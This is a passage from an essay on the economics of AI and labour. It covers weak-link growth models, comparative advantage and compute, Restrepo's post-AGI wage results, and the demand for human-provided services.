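In this model, the share of spending that goes to task i is αᵢ(Yᵢ/Y)^((σ−1)/σ). When σ is 0.3, the exponent is about −2.3, so if a task's output doubles while total output stays the same, its share falls to about a fifth of what it was.

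Computers are the best real example. Jones and Tonetti calculate that payments to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7 per cent of American private-sector income to 4.3 per cent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 per cent. The use of computing grew enormously over those years, but its price fell faster. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s. In the abstract of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) explains that this has not made anyone 100 million times more productive because, although computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

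The computer figures come from official data published in December 2024, before much of the investment in AI. They also cover a period when computers did only some tasks. A low elasticity of substitution between computing and human work would make computing's share fall in that period, but the share could still rise once computers could do the human work too.

### Past growth and unlimited software

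To find out how much automation contributed to past growth, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks firms had automated and when. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each one by different dates. By this count, machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, yet capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 per cent. In 2023 people did about a fifth of the tasks and earned 58 per cent of the income, as the weak-link view would predict.

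They then split growth in total factor productivity, which is output growth that extra machines and labour do not explain, into two parts. The first comes from people improving at their tasks and from sources unrelated to automation. The second is the capital share multiplied by the gap between how fast machines and people improve. For private business from 1950 to 2023, in per cent a year, the sum is roughly 1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6. Switching a task to a machine adds nothing at first, because a firm switches when the machine and the person cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving and the person would not have. Had firms kept improving their machines but used them only for tasks already automated in 1950, at least 87 per cent of this productivity growth would not have happened.

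Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement", and their results depend heavily on it. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, at least 57 per cent of growth would have disappeared. The finding that automation mattered a great deal holds up better under the second change than the first.

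The model also gives a simple answer to what would happen if AI made some tasks unlimited and free. If those tasks now take a share s of spending, then

new output ÷ old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP. If σ is 0.5, unlimited software would raise GDP by 2 per cent, the figure Jones gave in a talk in May 2026. If σ is 0.3, it would raise GDP by a little under 1 per cent. Jones also put cognitive labour at half of all inputs and calculated that GDP would rise by 19 per cent if machines replaced all of it, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), which summarises his published article. The formula gives 19 per cent when σ is 0.2.

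These figures are low partly because the formula holds the output of every other task fixed, which means the programmers and accountants whom AI replaces do no other work. If all the inputs to cognitive work moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there, output would rise by about 138 per cent instead of 19. Accountants cannot quickly become electricians, so 19 per cent may be a fair guess for the first few years, but it is a poor guide to the long run. For software, the correction adds only another 2 per cent.

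### The simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti use the same model to simulate the future. New ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, including research, and the extra output is used to produce more ideas. Weak links slow this feedback because each new idea helps little with the tasks that people still do.

They run the simulation twice. In the first version, machines across the economy improve as they have in private business since 1950. In Jones's May talk, this raises growth in income per person from 2.0 per cent a year to 2.3, then to 2.6 by about 2075 and to 3.0 later. After decades of faster growth, income is still only 15 per cent higher than it would have been at a steady 2 per cent. In the second version, which Jones calls "Moore's Law everywhere", all machines improve as fast as computers have. Growth starts at 4.7 per cent and reaches 7.3 per cent by 2030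 and 13 per cent by 2040. The numbers have changed between drafts, and in March the 2040 figure was 9.6 per cent.

Each version has three possible endings, which depend on the hardest tasks:

- If machines can eventually do every task, growth explodes and the capital share reaches 100 per cent. The labour share falls to zero, as Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, notes in a summary of an earlier talk.
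- If people always do 3 per cent of tasks, growth slows to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 per cent a year, and the capital share falls to zero. Labour receives everything.
- If the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never gets there, the capital share settles at about 38 per cent.

Whether labour earns all of income or none therefore depends on the last 3 per cent of tasks. The March draft reports that in the slower version the three growth paths are indistinguishable for 75 years, so during that time no one could use growth statistics to predict which outcome would follow.

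### The objection that automation will speed up

Many people who follow AI think these simulations are far too slow. In a July 2026 reply, the blog Bayesian Investor objects to the assumption that machines will take over the remaining tasks at roughly the historical rate, about 2 per cent of them a year. Most of the data behind that rate end between 2017 and 2023, before AI systems that can learn many kinds of work had much effect. The blog expects robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. Weak links such as energy supply would remain, but people would no longer earn wages from them.

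Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also objects that ideas in the model improve all tasks in fixed proportions, whereas real inventors have the most to gain from working on bottlenecks, and that the model has no digital workers. He suggests adding a third term to each task's output for AI workers whose numbers grow with investment, which could directly relieve the shortage of human labour. He admits that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

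Jones and Tonetti's own equations show how much the pace matters. In the version where the human share of tasks shrinks but never reaches zero, growth explodes if a number they call Φ exceeds one. It is roughly

Φ = (rate at which people improve + automation rate/(1−σ)) ÷ initial growth of total output.

With an automation rate of 1.7 per cent a year, this gives (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7)/3, or about one. With the computer industry's rate of 4 per cent, it gives about two. A critic who expects automation to accelerate can therefore accept the model and still get a very different forecast.

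Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly AI will improve. Bayesian Investor's claim that nearly all of the disagreement is about when capable robots will arrive therefore seems wrong for experts as a whole.

### Radiologists and programmers

Weak links also matter within a single job. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. Jones pointed out in his May talk that there are now more radiologists, and that they earn more. Reading scans is only one of their tasks, and when a machine does it well, the others become more valuable. He said that automating 75 per cent of a job's tasks can raise its pay, but that automating all of them lowers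 it, and he gave Uber drivers as an example of the latter.

Programming is the best place to look for the same effect in 2026, because AI has changed it most. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

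Weak links can account for the gap between coding and releases. If writing code was 36 per cent of the work behind a release, and AI made it 2.8 times as fast while everything else took as long as before, the total time would fall by 23 per cent and programmers could release 30 per cent more. But the same figures could mean that much of the extra code was not worth releasing. The flat downloads suggest that demand for new software is another limit, and that limit would not make programmers' remaining work more valuable.

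Google DeepMind's experience comes closer to a direct observation of the bottleneck. In October 2026 the company said that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). The company had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. But "steer or contribute" could cover anything from redesigning a program to approving a one-line fix, so the figure does not show how much human work remained.

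The evidence from programming fits the weak-link view for now, while people still do tasks that AI cannot do reliably, but it does not show whether they will keep those tasks. The economist Benjamin Jones argued in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) that bottlenecks and falling prices could make automation benefit workers, but only under certain conditions.

### When a machine can provide the care

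In the example of the hundred workers, care initially takes 91 workers and a day's pay is ten units of goods. If machines then make goods without labour, the workers are in a strong position as long as only people can provide care, because all hundred can do the one thing everybody still needs. The more goods the machines make, the more goods a unit of care can buy.

Then someone builds a machine that provides care just as well, at a cost of two units of goods per unit of care. Nobody will now pay a person more than two. Carers could go back to making goods, but a person without machines makes only one unit a day, so they accept two. Their wage has fallen from ten units of goods to two, even though they are as good at their work and people want as much care as before.

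The effect on living standards is smaller, because care has become cheaper too. A pair made up of one unit of goods and one unit of care now costs three units of goods, so a day's pay buys two-thirds of a pair. That is about a quarter less than the 0.91 it bought before the care machine, but more than the half it bought at the start. If buyers do not mind who provides their care, all hundred people can still find work.

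The labour share falls much further if the machines can make 1,000 units of goods a day or use some of that capacity for care. Say people provide 100 units of care, and the machines provide another 300 along with 400 units of goods. Total consumption is then over four times as high as it was with 91 human carers. Total income is worth 1,200 units of goods, of which workers earn 200, or 17 per cent. In the original example they earned all of it, because machines cost nothing. Workers are now poorer than they were just before the care machine arrived, even though the economy is much richer.

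Poor substitution between goods and care did not protect workers, because their wage depended on people being the only ones who could do an essential task. The elasticity of substitution is still zero, so buyers still insist on equal amounts of goods and care. Care is still essential, but it is no longer scarce, because machines can supply another unit of it for two units of goods.

Baumol's argument and the weak-link models therefore need at least one task essential to production that only people can do. Jones and Tonetti suggest some that may last several decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and Pascual Restrepo proves that in his model firms eventually automate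 all bottleneck work. Sport and Baumol's string quartet differ from rewiring because the audience may want human players even if machines could play better.

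## The view that comparative advantage keeps people employed

Baumol's argument and the weak-link models can explain continued employment only while there are essential tasks that machines cannot do. Some economists think people would have paid work even after machines could do them all. They argue that machines might be better than people at everything, but a machine busy with one task cannot do another at the same time, so firms would still gain by leaving some tasks to people.

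### Marc and his secretary

The economics blogger Noah Smith makes this argument in the widely read *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He describes a venture capitalist called Marc who types faster than his secretary but still employs the secretary, because every hour he spends typing is an hour he cannot spend on deals. Smith took the example from a textbook by Greg Mankiw, who got it from Paul Samuelson.

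Marc has an absolute advantage in both tasks, meaning he does both better than the secretary. But he gives up far more by typing than the secretary does, so the secretary has the comparative advantage in typing. Ricardo used the same reasoning in 1817 to explain why two countries can both gain from trade even if one makes everything with less labour. Each producer has a comparative advantage in something unless one is better than the other by exactly the same factor at every task.

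The economist Daniel Susskind illustrates comparative advantage with Lionel Messi. Suppose Messi were also the world's fastest knitter. He should still play football and leave the knitting to others, because he would give up an immense income by knitting for a living, while an ordinary knitter would earn almost nothing from football. Susskind calls this a "general equilibrium limit" on automation. Once wages and the cost of using machines have adjusted, firms will not use machines for everything that machines do better. For example, robots can already fold laundry faster than people, but a human cleaner costs much less.

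Marc's secretary has a job because there is only one Marc. Smith calls this a producer-specific constraint, meaning a limit that applies to one producer but not the other. For AI, he thinks the constraint is compute, since the world has a finite amount at any moment and human brains and muscles use none of it. In his example, some amount of compute produces $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor produces $200. If the same compute could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, using it as a doctor would forgo $1,000, so the human doctor sees the patient even though the AI would produce five times as much value in that role.

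Smith reposted the essay two years later on his blog, Noahpinion, because many readers thought he had promised plentiful, well-paid jobs however good AI became. He had said only that such a future was possible. That outcome depends on limits that apply to AI but not to people, and he now favours laws to stop data centres from taking the land and energy that people need.

### What a person could charge

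The most Marc will pay for typing depends on what his own time is worth. In an economy full of AI, wages would depend in the same way on what compute is worth.

Suppose that in an hour a chip running AI can do 100 units of research or write 10 letters, and a person can do 1 unit of research or write 2 letters. The chip is better at both, but it gives up 10 units of research for each letter it writes, while a person gives up half a unit, so the person should write the letters. If a unit of research is worth one unit of consumption, nobody will pay her more than 10 units of consumption for a letter, because a chip could write it for that price. She can therefore earn up to 20 an hour writing letters, compared with 1 doing research.

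She earns the full 20 only if chips write some of the letters too, because the chips' cost then sets the price. If people write all the letters anybody wants, they may compete with one another and push the price below 10.

Now suppose firms install so many chips that they run out of valuable research to do, and the best use of one more chip-hour adds only 2 units of consumption. A machine-written letter then costs 0.2, and a person can earn at most 0.4 an hour. She still has a comparative advantage in letters and still has work, but her pay has fallen by 98 per cent, to less than the 1 unit she could have earned from research before there were any chips.

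Her wage can also fall when software improves. If a chip-hour is still worth 100 but the chip can now write 1,000 letters in that time, a letter costs 0.1 and she would earn 0.2 an hour by writing. She does better to switch to research, where her comparative advantage now lies, but her wage drops from 20 to 1. Smith worries about such switches, because if AI took over medicine and people were needed in it again a decade later, the medical schools would have withered in the meantime.

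Many technologists told Smith that compute would become too cheap for comparative advantage to matter. He replied that no amount of compute makes it irrelevant, because more AI makes society richer, richer people spend more, and their spending raises the value of AI's best uses "without limit". He is right that comparative advantage survives at any price of compute, as the wage of 0.4 shows. But the price need not keep rising. A worker's wage depends on what the last chip-hour adds, and that can fall while the total value of all the chips goes up.

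So far the price of AI compute has moved as Smith expects. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, although the world's stock of AI compute had tripled in 2025. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than supply. The price rise may be temporary, however, because better software has made each chip more useful, and that may outweigh the growing number of chips only for a while.

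### Restrepo's two premises

Pascual Restrepo, who built the 2018 model of new tasks with Daron Acemoglu, has worked out what happens to wages in the long run. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, starts from two premises:

1. AI developers learn to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute. Restrepo calls this form of near-total automation artificial general intelligence, or AGI.
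2. Compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit.

He counts the energy that machines use for physical work as part of compute, and he assumes that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. In *Discussion*, a reply published with the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt this for sport, because spectators care about human struggle. They think the exception does little damage to the model, because unlimited growth in output requires machines to do only the tasks needed to keep it growing, which need not include every task that people do.

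In the model, the amount of any task that the economy completes is

X = L + Q/α,

where L is hours of human work, Q is the compute that firms use on the task, and α is the compute needed to match one hour of a person's work. In the example of the letters, α is 0.2 chip-hours for writing and 0.01 for research. Output can depend on the tasks in almost any way, as long as doubling all of them doubles output, a property that economists call constant returns to scale.

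Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if output can grow forever only if the economy does ever more of that work or its price rises without limit. His suggested examples are growing food, producing energy, advancing science and keeping order. Work is supplementary if output can keep growing while the amount of that work and its price both stay within bounds. His examples include arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and possibly academic economics.

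Restrepo's use of "bottleneck" has confused people. In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin recall that participants at the conference where Restrepo presented the paper asked him to find another word. Benzell proposed that a bottleneck is a task whose elasticity of substitution with other work is one or less, like the weak links of Jones and Tonetti. Restrepo's definition is much broader. In the earlier example, where the elasticity between goods and care is two, care does not hold back total output. But if only people provide care, its price still rises without limit as machines make more goods, so it is a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense. He counts work as supplementary only if buyers will never pay more than a certain price for it, however much they have of everything else.

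### Why machines end up doing some of everything

Restrepo proves that firms eventually use machines for all bottleneck work. AI does not keep specialising in some tasks and leaving the rest to people, as Ricardo's account of trading countries might suggest, because the supply of AI keeps growing.

Suppose that buyers want ten units of research with every letter, and call the combination a package. People work 100 hours, which is enough for 200 letters. With 20 chip-hours, full specialisation works perfectly, because the chips do 2,000 units of research and the people write 200 letters, which makes 200 packages. With 200 chip-hours, the chips could do 20,000 units of research, but people could still write only 200 letters, so output would still be 200 packages. If the chips instead spend 90 of their hours on letters, they and the people produce 1,100 packages.

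Chips now write most of the letters, so their cost sets the price at 10 units of research. A person earns 20 units of research an hour, which buys exactly one package. Adding more chips does not change this:

| Chip-hours | Packages produced | A person's hourly pay, in packages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 300 | 1 | 33% |
| 200 | 1,100 | 1 | 9% |
| 2,000 | 10,100 | 1 | 1% |

Restrepo points out that Ricardo's principle does not require both sides to specialise. When one country is much larger than the other, it makes both goods, and its costs set their relative price. AI takes the place of the larger country in his model.

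Supplementary work is the exception. If buyers would never pay as much as 10 for a letter, firms would not use chips to write letters. People could do all the letter-writing, but they would earn less than 20 an hour. Firms leave this work to people because enough workers will do it for less than the compute would cost. Such a job can be safe from automation and still offer no prospect of a rising wage.

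### What people earn in the long run

Once machines do some of all bottleneck work, a person who competes with them earns

wage = A × CEU.

A is what one more unit of compute adds to output. A person's CEU, the "compute-equivalent units" of her skill, is the compute needed to replace her in the task where replacing her takes the most compute. In the first example, A × CEU is 100 × 0.2 = 20, and when a chip-hour was worth 2, it was 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. People should do whatever saves the most compute, which may not be what they do best or what matters most to society.

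If all work is a bottleneck, total output settles into the form

Y = A × (Q + all the compute that people's work replaces).

Before AGI, extra machines could make workers more productive, because machines did some tasks and people did the ones that went with them. In this equation, people's work and compute are added together, so more compute makes the economy richer without making anybody's work more valuable. Labour's share of income is at most the share of this total that people supply, so it falls towards zero as Q grows.

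In the long run of Restrepo's model, A stays above zero. More compute can reduce the value of an extra chip-hour during the transition, but that value eventually stops falling, and so do wages. The model therefore supports neither Smith's claim that the value of compute rises without limit nor the fear that people's work will become worthless. The value levels off because the model has constant returns to scale. Compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs, so doubling both always doubles output.

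Thompson and colleagues think this is a strong assumption. Scarce materials such as rare earths might limit output even if machines do all the work. Output in Restrepo's model also represents people's wellbeing, which Thompson and colleagues note may not double when consumption does. Richer people change what they buy, as Lashkari found with Comin and Mestieri, and they can reach satiation. If extra compute runs into such limits, its value keeps falling, and the wage of 0.4 is a better guide to the future than a constant wage.

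In an extension of the model, however, wages keep rising. Restrepo lets firms use some compute for scientific research, which makes all production more efficient. If compute grows at a rate g, technology then improves at g/β, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and output grows at g + g/β. His equation for output implies that a person's wage rises with technology, although he stresses labour's falling share. If compute grew by 10 per cent a year and β were two, output would grow by 15 per cent a year and wages by 5 per cent. Wages would then double in about 14 years, even as labour's share of income went to zero. This is the strongest support in the model for Smith's view that people could share in the gains.

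### The no-AI zone

Restrepo also proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as they were before it. His proof imagines a small, representative group of workers who move to a zone without AI and produce things the old way:

1. With constant returns to scale, 1 per cent of the workforce can produce 1 per cent of what all workers produced before AGI. In his starting economy there is no compute, so that output was all wages.
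2. The rest of the economy loses what these workers were adding to it. In a competitive market, that equals their current wages.
3. A competitive economy already produces as much as it can with the resources it has, so moving the workers cannot raise total output. What the zone gains is therefore no more than what the economy loses, and current wages are at least as high as the old ones.

In the package example, a person without chips needs ten hours for the research and half an hour for the letter, so she makes about 0.095 packages an hour in the zone. She earns one package an hour outside it. The argument doesn't require anyone to move, only that firms would already have rearranged production if that had been worthwhile.

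The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. In the case where the wage fell to 0.4, the worker would have been better off in a no-AI zone where her research still earned 1, which the theorem rules out. This can happen if the zone also needs something that AI companies want, such as land, and has to outbid them for it. Benzell makes this objection in the podcast, saying that a very powerful AI might use up the wood before people could make anything from it. Restrepo accepts the point, but replies that the sum of wages and the income from land and similar resources would still rise, though workers who own no land could still be worse off.

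Restrepo compares the economy after AGI with one that has no compute, rather than with the economy of 2026. Thompson and colleagues argue that it is unclear whether workers would gain from a move from today's partial automation to full automation. They cite Autor and Thompson's finding that wages fall when machines take over workers' most expert tasks. They also warn that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to stop paying workers what their labour adds. The theorem also concerns only total wages, so some workers could lose a great deal while others gain more.

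### How much compute it would take

Restrepo's figures suggest that labour's share would not collapse as soon as AGI arrived. He puts one human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and all the world's computers at about 10²¹. Eight billion brains make 8 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁷, so compute would have to grow between 80,000-fold and eight-million-fold before people supplied less than half of total computing power. Restrepo's 10¹⁸ is for a single brain, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, gives 10¹⁸ as the figure for all human brains combined. On that figure, people would already supply only about a thousandth of the total.

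Restrepo's estimate for the world's computers dates from 2023, and compute has grown a lot since. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 giant data centres have, or will have once built, the capacity of about 12 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. This was roughly 27 per cent of the AI compute in use, so the total would be about 44 million H100s. Such comparisons count simple 8-bit operations, of which an H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ a second (Epoch AI, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). That makes about 9 × 10²² operations a second worldwide, some 90 times his figure.

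The remaining growth could take a few years or several decades. The list of findings in Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes an estimate that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock kept up that pace, people would supply less than half of it after about seven to twelve years:

| Operations per brain, per second | Growth needed | Years at 2.5-fold a year | Years at 30% a year |
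|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 900-fold | 7 | 26 |
| 10¹⁸ | 90,000-fold | 12 | 43 |

The slower column uses the rate at which AI chips have been getting cheaper per unit of computing, and roughly shows what would happen if spending on them stopped growing. Spending may well slow down, since Epoch AI put it at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026 and argued that it cannot keep growing this fast unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Thompson and colleagues add that ordinary processors improved by 52 per cent a year around the turn of the century but by only 4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018. They think compute might even stop growing if AI stays too expensive to replace people. Restrepo's second premise would then fail, and labour would keep a substantial share of income.

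The number of operations in a brain is also a poor measure of what AI needs to replace a worker. The model depends on the compute that the best available software uses, which could be more or much less than a brain uses. Thompson and colleagues report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. If software could do a person's work with a hundredth of the operations of a brain, the growth needed would be only 9-fold to 900-fold, or about two to seven years at the recent pace. Wages need not fall, because each chip would also produce more, but labour's share of income would fall much sooner.

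### A smooth transition and a jagged one

What happens to workers on the way depends on whether chips or software run short. Restrepo describes the two extremes.

If compute is the limit, the software to automate a task exists before firms have enough chips to use it everywhere, so firms start with the tasks that need the least compute. The pay of workers who do those tasks slips for a while as they move to other tasks within their skills. Machines take over the last of the tasks these workers can do only when their pay has risen to the cost of the compute that would replace them, so nobody's wage drops suddenly, and total wages rise throughout.

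If algorithms are what limits automation, chips are plentiful and firms automate a task as soon as the software for it works. Wages can then jump up or down. When machines can do the last task left to a group of workers, the group's pay must drop, because those workers had been the only suppliers of something everybody needed. The carers in the earlier example lost four-fifths of their pay, measured in goods, when a machine could provide care. In Noahpinion, Smith describes a similar result in a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages fall steeply, but not to zero, when machines take over the last task.

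Recent experience has elements of both kinds of transition. Lichtenberg sees the second in today's labour market and points to building workers on data-centre projects, who earn about 32 per cent more than those on other sites because AI cannot yet do their work. Software has also improved in sudden leaps. In October 2025, Thompson and colleagues cited the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning puzzles as evidence that some tasks might need enormous amounts of compute, because the best AI scored 16 per cent and the average person 62. Newer models have scored far higher.

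The rising rents for AI chips suggest that compute is also scarce. If replacing a person took as many operations as a brain performs, today's AI chips could replace only between 90,000 and nine million people, even with perfect software. Cost can also delay automation. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of visual tasks, such as inspecting products, which estimated that people would remain cheaper for some of them for decades, even if the cost of automating them halved every year. They expect compute to limit the automation of some tasks and software to limit that of others, and they urge economists to measure which matters more.

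### Some work, at some wage

As long as compute is scarce, there is some wage above zero at which it is profitable to give work to a person instead of a machine. This holds even if machines can do every task, whereas the arguments from growing wants and weak links require some task that only people can do. But firms may not offer jobs at that wage, since hiring and managing people also costs money, and people may not accept them. Someone with another source of income might well turn down 0.4 units an hour.

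Comparative advantage does not determine how high wages are. Susskind makes this point about his own argument, and in some of his models wages fall to zero as people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks. People have always been far better than machines at most of their paid work, so nobody has seen what a whole workforce earns from comparative advantage alone. Smith observes that somewhere in the rich world there is probably a worker who is worse than his reader at every skill and still makes a decent living. AI differs from that reader because companies can manufacture more chips to run it, while nobody can make copies of a person.

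The two economists on the podcast are fairly optimistic about pay but pessimistic about labour's share of income. Benzell gave a 70 per cent chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today, and raised it to 71 per cent after discussing Restrepo's paper. He was over 90 per cent confident that labour's share would fall steeply, perhaps from about 60 per cent to between 5 and 20 per cent. Neither he nor Fradkin expected it to drop below 1 per cent within that century, partly because some work may always require a person.

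Even a good wage would mean less than it does now if Restrepo is right. He writes that the economy would collapse today if half of all workers stopped working, but that after AGI "we would not be missed". In the packages example with 2,000 chip-hours, the same walkout would reduce output by 0.5 per cent.

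## The view that people will pay for other people's work

Restrepo assumes that compute can replace the human touch, but some economists think many customers would still prefer a person. They expect that once machines make most things cheaply, people will spend more of their money on goods and services that they value partly because a person provides them. For example, customers who came to hear a pianist could be disappointed by a machine, even if it played perfectly.

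### The relational sector

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas argues that as people get richer, their spending will shift toward what he calls the relational sector, the part of the economy that sells these human-intrinsic goods, just as it once shifted away from food. He thinks many relational goods have an income elasticity above one, partly because people want what others cannot have. The cost disease would add to the effect, but he relies mainly on rising incomes, so he would expect the relational sector to grow relative to the rest of the economy even if automation advanced at the same rate everywhere.

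The workers Imas has in mind include nurses, therapists, teachers, childcare workers, personal chefs, tailors, clergy, and hotel and restaurant staff. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason*, quotes him as calling artists and performers "red herrings". Imas says customers also value dealing with Starbucks baristas, who are neither artists nor performers.

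He writes that these sectors already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States, roughly three in ten workers. The figure covers whole sectors, so it presumably includes workers customers never meet, such as hospital accountants and dishwashers. In the interview with Patel, Imas said that economists lack the data to separate relational jobs from the rest. To get it, he would ask customers what they would pay for a service that machines produce entirely, and what they would pay if a person did one of the tasks.

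A job may survive automation if people will pay for a person to do just one of its tasks. Suppose machines take over a doctor's insurance forms, calls to drug companies and everything else except giving patients the diagnosis and offering support. If patients will pay more to have a person do this, Imas counts the doctor's job as relational. He expects medicine and teaching, which are about half relational today, to become more so, while a lorry driver has no such task. There may still be work for fewer doctors. If talking to patients takes a quarter of a doctor's time and machines do the rest, patients must want four times as much conversation to keep every doctor busy.

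Seb Krier, whom the Justified Posteriors podcast episode *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM* introduced as Google DeepMind's policy lead for AGI, has made a similar argument in a personal capacity. He expects a period of perhaps ten to twenty years in which people and AI together do better than AI alone. He thinks it would end only when people get in the way, compute is abundant, bottlenecks have disappeared and nobody wants anything from a person. He considers these conditions stringent, but the last is stricter than it needs to be, because many people would be out of work long before demand for human services reached zero. Krier also suggests, in an argument Imas adopts, that this demand might last because provenance, meaning who made a thing, stays scarce even when the things themselves are plentiful.

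Imas claims less than some of his admirers do. He claims that in rich countries spending and employment will move towards the relational sector and labour's share of income will not fall to zero. But he writes that this share may well shrink, and that land, energy and compute may also absorb a great deal of income. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), by contrast, predicted that the relational sector "will explode". Imas is more worried about poorer countries that depend on making commodities for rich ones. Even in rich countries, he told Lichtenberg, a good outcome depends on the change being slow enough for workers to adapt. In a later note about his group's research at Google DeepMind, he wrote that AI would probably affect wages before it affected employment.

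### Pianists and waiters

The economist Adam Ozimek looks at jobs that machines could have taken over long ago. His February 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, begins with the pianola, a self-playing piano that Edwin Votey invented in 1895. Hotels and bars still hire pianists, and more than 200,000 Americans work as musicians or composers, the most since at least 1850. A reader replied that the American population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900 and the number of musicians only two and a half times. There are therefore only about half as many musicians per head as in 1900, and the number per head is what matters if such work is to keep a whole population employed.

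Ozimek's other main example is waiters. In 2013 the restaurant chain Chili's introduced tablets that let diners order and pay at the table, and thousands of restaurants now have them. The United States still has 1.9 million waiters, and official forecasters expect the number to fall by only 1 per cent in a decade. Ozimek observes that Olive Garden gives its customers both a tablet and a waiter, and that expensive restaurants are less likely to use tablets. But waiters also carry plates, which tablets cannot do, so pianists are better evidence that customers prefer to be served by people.

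Ozimek thinks the human touch is a normal good, meaning that people buy more of it as their incomes rise. This is a weaker claim than Imas's. If the income elasticity of human services were 0.5 and incomes rose tenfold, people would spend about three times as much on these services, but the services' share of their budgets would fall by two-thirds.

He also accepts that customers may give up the human touch if machines offer enough in return. Recorded sound put cinema musicians out of work, and most people buy factory-made furniture. Some workers might find nobody willing to pay even the lowest wage they would accept. Ozimek would respond by subsidising wages and redistributing income, which would also give more people the money to buy human services. A wage subsidy can raise pay and employment only if employers already want some workers, and he relies on customers' preference for human work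 to ensure that they do. Another reader objected that Americans fiercely resist even modest redistribution. Ozimek calls this a political problem rather than an economic one.

### Why a customer might want a person

Daniel Susskind gives three kinds of reason for preferring work done by a person: aesthetic reasons, achievement and empathy. Aesthetic reasons apply to art such as the Sistine Chapel ceiling, where visitors admire both the painting and the fact that a human being made it.

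Chess shows that spectators want to see what a person can do, even when a computer can do it better. After the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, Kasparov hoped that a person working with a computer would stay ahead of a computer alone. This was true for a while, but it is no longer clear that the person adds anything. People kept watching human players, and by the end of 2022 chess was more popular than it had been since the 1972 match between Bobby Fischer and Boris Spassky.

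Susskind distinguishes two kinds of empathy: understanding what someone feels and feeling it with them. Machines can already understand feelings, often better than people can, but he sees no progress on sharing them and thinks that would take a conscious machine. Someone who is dying may want another person to share their suffering, and no treatment, however good, can replace that.

Susskind suspects that professionals overestimate how often their clients want empathy. People used to deal with a cashier or an accountant because they had no alternative, and many switched to automated checkouts and tax software as soon as they could. They wanted to pay for their shopping or file a tax return, and the conversation was incidental. The same doubt applies to nannies. Understanding AI's *Seven big advantages human workers have over AI* treats them as the clearest case of lasting demand and argues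 that babies need contact with people. That argument rests on what is good for babies, so it would lose much of its force if babies did just as well with robots.

Tastes can also change. Susskind doubts that patients will always insist on a human doctor, no matter how much better machines get at diagnosis. He even thinks listeners may come to prefer music by AI, out of wonder at a system that can draw on everyone's experience at once.

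### Moral limits and the law

Some people believe that a person rather than a machine ought to do certain work, whether or not anyone would enjoy it more that way. Susskind calls these beliefs moral limits to automation. His examples include firing weapons, sentencing criminals and making life-or-death medical decisions. Some hold that only humans are capable of moral judgement, others that only a person can be accountable for a decision, and others that a human judge shows solidarity with the person on trial. Many also think people should be the ones to make sure AI acts on human values.

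Susskind argues that these limits are firm only for people who care how a decision is made and not at all how good it is. Everyone else, he says, should accept the machine once it performs well enough. For example, some people want human decision-makers because humans can explain their decisions. But when pressed, doctors often attribute a diagnosis to instinct or experience, and a machine may one day give a clearer account. Susskind thinks even purists will find their principles harder to hold as machines improve.

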